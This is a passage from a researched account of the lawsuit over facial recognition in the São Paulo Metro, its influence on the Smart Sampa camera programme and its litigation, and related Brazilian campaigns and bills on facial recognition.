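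The station count in the release is another reason to treat it with caution. ISS described an expansion to "55 additional" stations beyond the 18 on Line 3, which would make 73. The Metrô has 63 stations, including 11 on a monorail line outside the SME-3 contract, according to a Metrô de São Paulo presentation with figures up to September 2025. Fifty-five is closer to the total for the three SME-3 lines.

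ISS named the state's Secretariat of Public Security and São Paulo's city hall as partners in the project. Eight months earlier, the Metrô had dismissed cooperation with the security authorities as conjecture, a position that is now harder to defend. But the partners may have given only advice, money or their support, and ISS did not mention any exchange of data. The press release does not establish that the Metrô had signed the agreement it said it would need before using an outside database.

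The contract continued. MetrôCPTM, a news site about São Paulo's railways, reported on 19 December 2023 that the Metrô had signed a second amendment earlier that month and that the price had gone up. In its 2025 presentation, well after the date Garcia had given for the other two lines, Metrô de São Paulo listed SME-3 among the systems being implemented and modernised. The presentation did not mention face matching, so it confirms that SME-3 was still part of the company's plans, but not that facial recognition was in use.

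In August 2024, two years after Judge Thomé turned away the four organisations to keep the proceedings quick, the lawsuit was still at the stage where the judge settles which facts are in dispute and how the parties will prove them. Both parties were waiting for the expert examination they had requested. This is the last confirmed status of the case, and it comes from a web page that Mendonça consulted on 19 August 2024 and cites in his monograph of that year.

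Mendonça still wrote of facial recognition in the metro as something that might happen, almost two years after ISS had announced it. His analysis relies on the parties' early filings, which describe plans for the system, so his wording does not show that the function was off in 2024. A court-appointed expert with access to the control centre could determine whether it was on by checking the software's settings and alert records. If the Metrô has been matching faces, the expert could also measure the software's error rate on real passengers, which neither side could do in 2022.

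## The case's influence on later disputes and lawmaking

The claimants wanted the suit to have effects beyond the São Paulo Metro. In 2022 Sheila de Carvalho of Artigo 19 Brasil told Global Voices that it could help establish more protective rules for personal data, because judges were still working out how to apply the LGPD. Setting a national precedent required a ruling on whether the law allows facial recognition in public places, but no court had issued one in this case by August 2024. Anyone citing the case could therefore use only the parties' arguments and an overturned injunction. The best evidence that people still cited it comes from a dispute over the city's own cameras.

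### The council hearing on Smart Sampa

In 2022 São Paulo's city government was preparing a tender for Smart Sampa, a network of 20,000 street cameras with facial recognition. The city council's human rights committee held a hearing on the plan on 3 November, and speakers repeatedly brought up the Metrô (Câmara Municipal de São Paulo, 2022). Councillor Daniel Annenberg said he had requested the hearing because the Metrô's project worried him. His statement is direct evidence of influence, although he credited the project and not the lawsuit.

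Eduardo Suplicy, who chaired the committee, praised the injunction against the Metrô and said that Smart Sampa needed the same care. He spoke as if the injunction were still in force, but the appeal court had lifted it 24 days earlier. Annenberg corrected him in the next speech, adding that the court had lifted it because the LGPD permits facial recognition used exclusively for public security.

If the court had reasoned as Annenberg reports, other authorities could have cited the ruling to support their own systems. But a 2022 note by the law firm BMA, which discusses Smart Sampa and the Metrô case together, quotes only the court's findings on urgency and harm. Annenberg may have mistaken one of the Metrô's arguments for the court's reasoning.

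Luã Cruz, a researcher at Idec, cited the case to warn against buying a system before examining it. He told the committee that the judges had pointed to the cost of switching off a system already under contract, and that it was hard to argue for leaving the metro's cameras unused after more than R$50 million had been spent on them. The injunction partly supports his account, since Judge Thomé had let installation continue because of the investment and the contract.

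Cruz urged the councillors to stop Smart Sampa before the city signed anything. He also asked them to pass city bill 419/2022, signed by Annenberg and several colleagues, which would restrict public bodies' use of facial recognition. He said Smart Sampa's specification ran to more than 100 pages, with one weak paragraph on the LGPD. It also provided for links to municipal data on health, schooling and taxes, which went well beyond anything the Metrô had described.

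Another speaker, Tiago Gomes Marcílio of the University of São Paulo's artificial intelligence centre, wanted officials to press the Metrô to disclose its impact report, which Judge Thomé had sealed. An adviser from the city comptroller's office agreed that a project like Smart Sampa needed risk analysis both before and after it started.

### The Smart Sampa litigation

The municipal audit court, which reviews the city's spending, was the first body to suspend the tender. It did so in December 2022 after receiving six complaints, and released the tender in late April 2023 once the city had answered 35 points. According to an Agência Brasil report carried by J1 Diário, the court's members were still concerned about what face-matching algorithms would mean for individual rights. The report does not connect the suspension with the Metrô case.

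Councillor Silvia Ferraro and others then sued the city. The court file describes their suit as a popular action, which any citizen can bring against an unlawful public act, though J1 Diário calls it a public civil action. On 18 May 2023, five days before the bidding, Judge Luis Manuel Fonseca Pires suspended the tender.

His decision (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo (2023)) never mentions the Metrô case. He referred instead to academic research, to bans in San Francisco and Boston, and to bills before Congress and the city council. He gave these reasons:

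- **Racism.** He cited research finding that 90% of people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil in 2019 were black, some of them innocent. The percentage also depends on where police put cameras and whose names are on the lists.
- **The presumption of innocence.** Brazilian law presumes that official acts are legitimate, and people tend to think of technology as neutral. Together, he reasoned, these would give a match so much weight that the suspect would have to disprove it.
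- **Data protection.** The system could collect and store data on a large scale without consulting the people on camera, contrary to the principles of the LGPD.
- **The missing statute.** The city could not know what to buy until a law defined how it might process the data.

Judge Pires accepted that the technology could speed up police planning and information sharing, and he saw no permanent legal bar to it, but he wanted legislation and studies first. That condition was harder to meet than Judge Thomé's objection that the Metrô had not explained its purposes, which the company could have answered with better documents. He also intervened before there was a contract, so he did not have to weigh money already spent against the rights of passers-by. Cruz had recommended this timing, though nothing in the decision suggests that the judge knew of his advice.

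The city's defence was similar to the Metrô's. It promised to use the data only for public security while invoking the LGPD, and said it would delete unrequested data within 30 days. It also promised to consider only matches of at least 90% and to have trained staff examine each alert before anyone acted on it.

Within days, Judge Paola Lorena, the rapporteur in the appeal court's 3rd Public Law Chamber, lifted the suspension, and the city moved the bidding to 26 May. She wrote that there was no evidence that video monitoring would reinforce social or racial discrimination. J1 Diário quotes only that sentence of her decision, so she may have cited the Metrô case elsewhere in it.

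Appeal judges overturned both injunctions, and in both cases they thought the claimants had not shown enough danger. Judge Pires had insisted that the risks were imminent and not speculative, while the chamber in the Metrô case had called similar warnings "premature and inconclusive". The second reversal did not necessarily follow the first, since they came from different chambers and every urgent order has to meet the same test of danger. Still, the shared outcome puts future claimants in a difficult position, because they cannot point to local errors until a system is running, and by then the authority has already paid for it.

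### Smart Sampa in operation

Smart Sampa now provides some of the evidence that was missing in 2022 and 2023. The *Relatório de Transparência*, the São Paulo city government's first report on the system, covers the six months from 21 November 2024, when facial recognition began. Its annexes include the operating procedure and an impact report, the kind of document that the Metrô had asked the court to seal.

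By October 2026, the Smart Sampa network had grown to 50,000 cameras. The Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão* credits it with the capture of 3,629 fugitives and with helping police make 6,850 arrests of people caught in the act. Farias (2026) reported in *Prefeitura de SP lança helicóptero com câmera para reconhecimento facial* that in June the city also launched a helicopter with a facial recognition camera connected to the network.

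The authorities have a substantial case for the system. Courts had ordered the arrest of most of the fugitives, and many might have stayed free without the cameras. City officials told AFP that robberies fell by nearly 15% in 2025 (*Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents*, 2026). In November 2026 the Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa ajuda GCM a localizar 300 pessoas desaparecidas na capital* announced that the system had helped find 300 missing people. At the 2022 hearing Bianca Kremer, a digital law researcher, had challenged anyone to name a child whom facial recognition had found in Brazil. The city's figure covers missing people in general, so it only partly meets her challenge. The Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Jornal francês Le Monde projeta tecnologia do Smart Sampa em cenário internacional* puts residents' approval of the programme at 91%.

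Not all of these numbers are evidence for facial recognition. An officer watching a screen can spot a robbery without knowing who the robber is, so face matching may have contributed little to arrests in the act. The fall in robberies may have other causes too. Nearly half the captured fugitives were in a category labelled "other", and a critical report cited by AFP found that almost all of these owed child support. Those arrests carried out court orders, but they are weaker evidence for the city's claim that the system fights crime.

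AFP calculated from the transparency reports that police had to release more than 8% of the people they arrested as fugitives in the first year. At least 59 had been mistaken for someone else, and at least 141 were arrested on outdated warrants. In December 2025 police held an 80-year-old man for hours because the system misidentified him as a rapist. In another case armed police handcuffed a patient at a mental health centre on a warrant that was no longer valid.

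If those 200 cases make up most of the 8%, police arrested the wrong person in roughly 2% of fugitive arrests. This is compatible with the estimate that most alerts in the metro could be false, because AFP counted arrests, which come after staff check the alerts. Together, the two figures suggest that human review filters out many errors but not all.

The city holds the judiciary responsible for outdated warrants, and its security secretary, Orlando Morando, said that no one had stayed in prison by mistake. Blaming the judiciary is reasonable, but a system that checks faces across the city will turn more clerical errors into arrests than occasional police checks would, and even a few hours of wrongful detention can harm a person. On race, Morando said that the system had no prejudice, but the official data cannot confirm this because they omit the race of more than half the people jailed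 after Smart Sampa identified them.

Data security has also been a problem. The 2023 tender documents rated unauthorised access to personal data as highly probable, and Bolina (2026) reported in *Vazamentos do Smart Sampa expõem riscos da vigilância em SP* that two leaks had since exposed data from the system.

The city governs the programme through Municipal Decree 63.552. The executive issued the decree, so it is not the prior legislation that Judge Pires had called for. Molero Junior (2025) examines the decree's constitutionality in *Reconhecimento facial na segurança pública e o racismo estrutural*.

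### The campaign and the open letter

Some of the claimants were also campaigning for a nationwide ban. Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take my face out of your sights") is a campaign of more than 50 organisations against facial recognition in public security. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais de reconhecimento* (2022) sets out the campaign's founding demands. The open letter is dated 8 March 2022, five days after the petition against the Metrô. Idec, Intervozes and Artigo 19 signed it, as did LAPIN, IP.rec and CPDH, which later tried to join the lawsuit as *amici curiae*.

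The signatories asked for a permanent ban rather than a moratorium, arguing that better software would only make it easier to track the groups that current software misidentifies. They also wanted governments to stop existing projects, publish impact reports with error rates and compensate people whose rights the systems had violated. Finally, they called on public defenders and other institutions to take governments to court where necessary, as two defenders' offices had just done in São Paulo.

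On 20 June 2022 the coalition emailed the letter to the Senate's commission of jurists on artificial intelligence, with a copy to the ANPD. The injunction against the Metrô was then in force, but the letter does not mention it or the lawsuit. It cites the judgment against ViaQuatro, and its only reference to the earlier evidence action is a link to a press report on the 2020 order for the Metrô to explain its camera project. The campaign and the 2022 lawsuit appear to be parallel efforts by the same network of organisations, and neither seems to have caused the other.

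### The federal bills

The Senate commission's work led to bill 2338/2023, a general law on artificial intelligence introduced by Senator Rodrigo Pacheco. The version that the Senate passed in December 2024 would ban remote biometric identification in real time in places open to the public, but with broad exceptions:

- criminal investigations, if a judge gives prior authorisation, other evidence is unavailable and the offence is not a minor one;
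- searches for crime victims and missing people, and serious, imminent threats to life or safety;
- people caught committing crimes that carry more than two years in prison;
- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants.

These exceptions would cover most of what the Metrô and the city have said they want to do, but they would not resolve the claimants' objection to measuring everyone's face. The bill is therefore much closer to the authorities' position than to the open letter's.

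The other proposal would supply the separate statute that article 4 of the LGPD requires for policing, and it has two versions. A commission of jurists wrote a draft for the Chamber of Deputies that would forbid continuous live identification of people in general, unless it served an individual criminal case and both a statute and a court order authorised it. Bill 1515/2022, by the deputy Coronel Armando, follows the draft's structure but is more permissive. As Mendonça reads it, the bill would let authorities process and share sensitive data to investigate crimes under existing rules of criminal procedure. He objects that those rules do not cover facial recognition. The bill would also require automated systems to be auditable and prohibit profiling that leads to discrimination. LAPIN recommended shelving the bill.

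In 2024, bill 1515/2022 was waiting for the Chamber to set up a committee. That December, the Senate passed the AI bill and sent it to the Chamber too. It is unconfirmed whether either bill had moved further by late 2026.

One of the pending bills that Judge Pires listed in 2023, Bill 2392/2022, is closer to the claimants' arguments. It would prohibit public and private bodies from using facial recognition to identify people without a prior report on the impact on privacy. The claimants had complained that the Metrô did not prepare its report beforehand, but the judge did not connect the bill with their case. Mendonça argues that the lawsuit shows why Brazil needs a specific law, but does not claim that it prompted any of these proposals.

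### Mendonça's assessment of the case

Mendonça chose the Metrô case from more than 250 facial recognition projects in Brazil partly because he believed it was the first to bring mass surveillance with the technology before a court. To check, he searched for "facial recognition" in the case-law databases of the Supreme Court, the Superior Court of Justice, the federal courts and all 27 state courts. The cases he found concerned other uses, such as identifying suspects from photographs or signing contracts with a face scan.

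He may well be right that the case was the first, but his search is weak evidence for it. He reports finding no similar dispute, yet by 2024 the Smart Sampa suit was a year old and São Paulo courts at two levels had issued decisions in it. Since his search missed that suit, it could also have missed an earlier one.

Mendonça mainly criticizes the parties for not addressing the use of facial recognition matches as criminal evidence. The Code of Criminal Procedure regulates in-person identification by a witness but has no rules for matches made by software. He would restrict their use as evidence while the error rates and the law remain uncertain.

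Mendonça thinks the claimants could have strengthened their case with this argument, since a public civil action can also protect people who may face prosecution. Judge Pires addressed part of the problem in the Smart Sampa case when he warned that a match would shift the burden of proof to the suspect. Mendonça notes that the judges in the Metrô case can still address it in later decisions.
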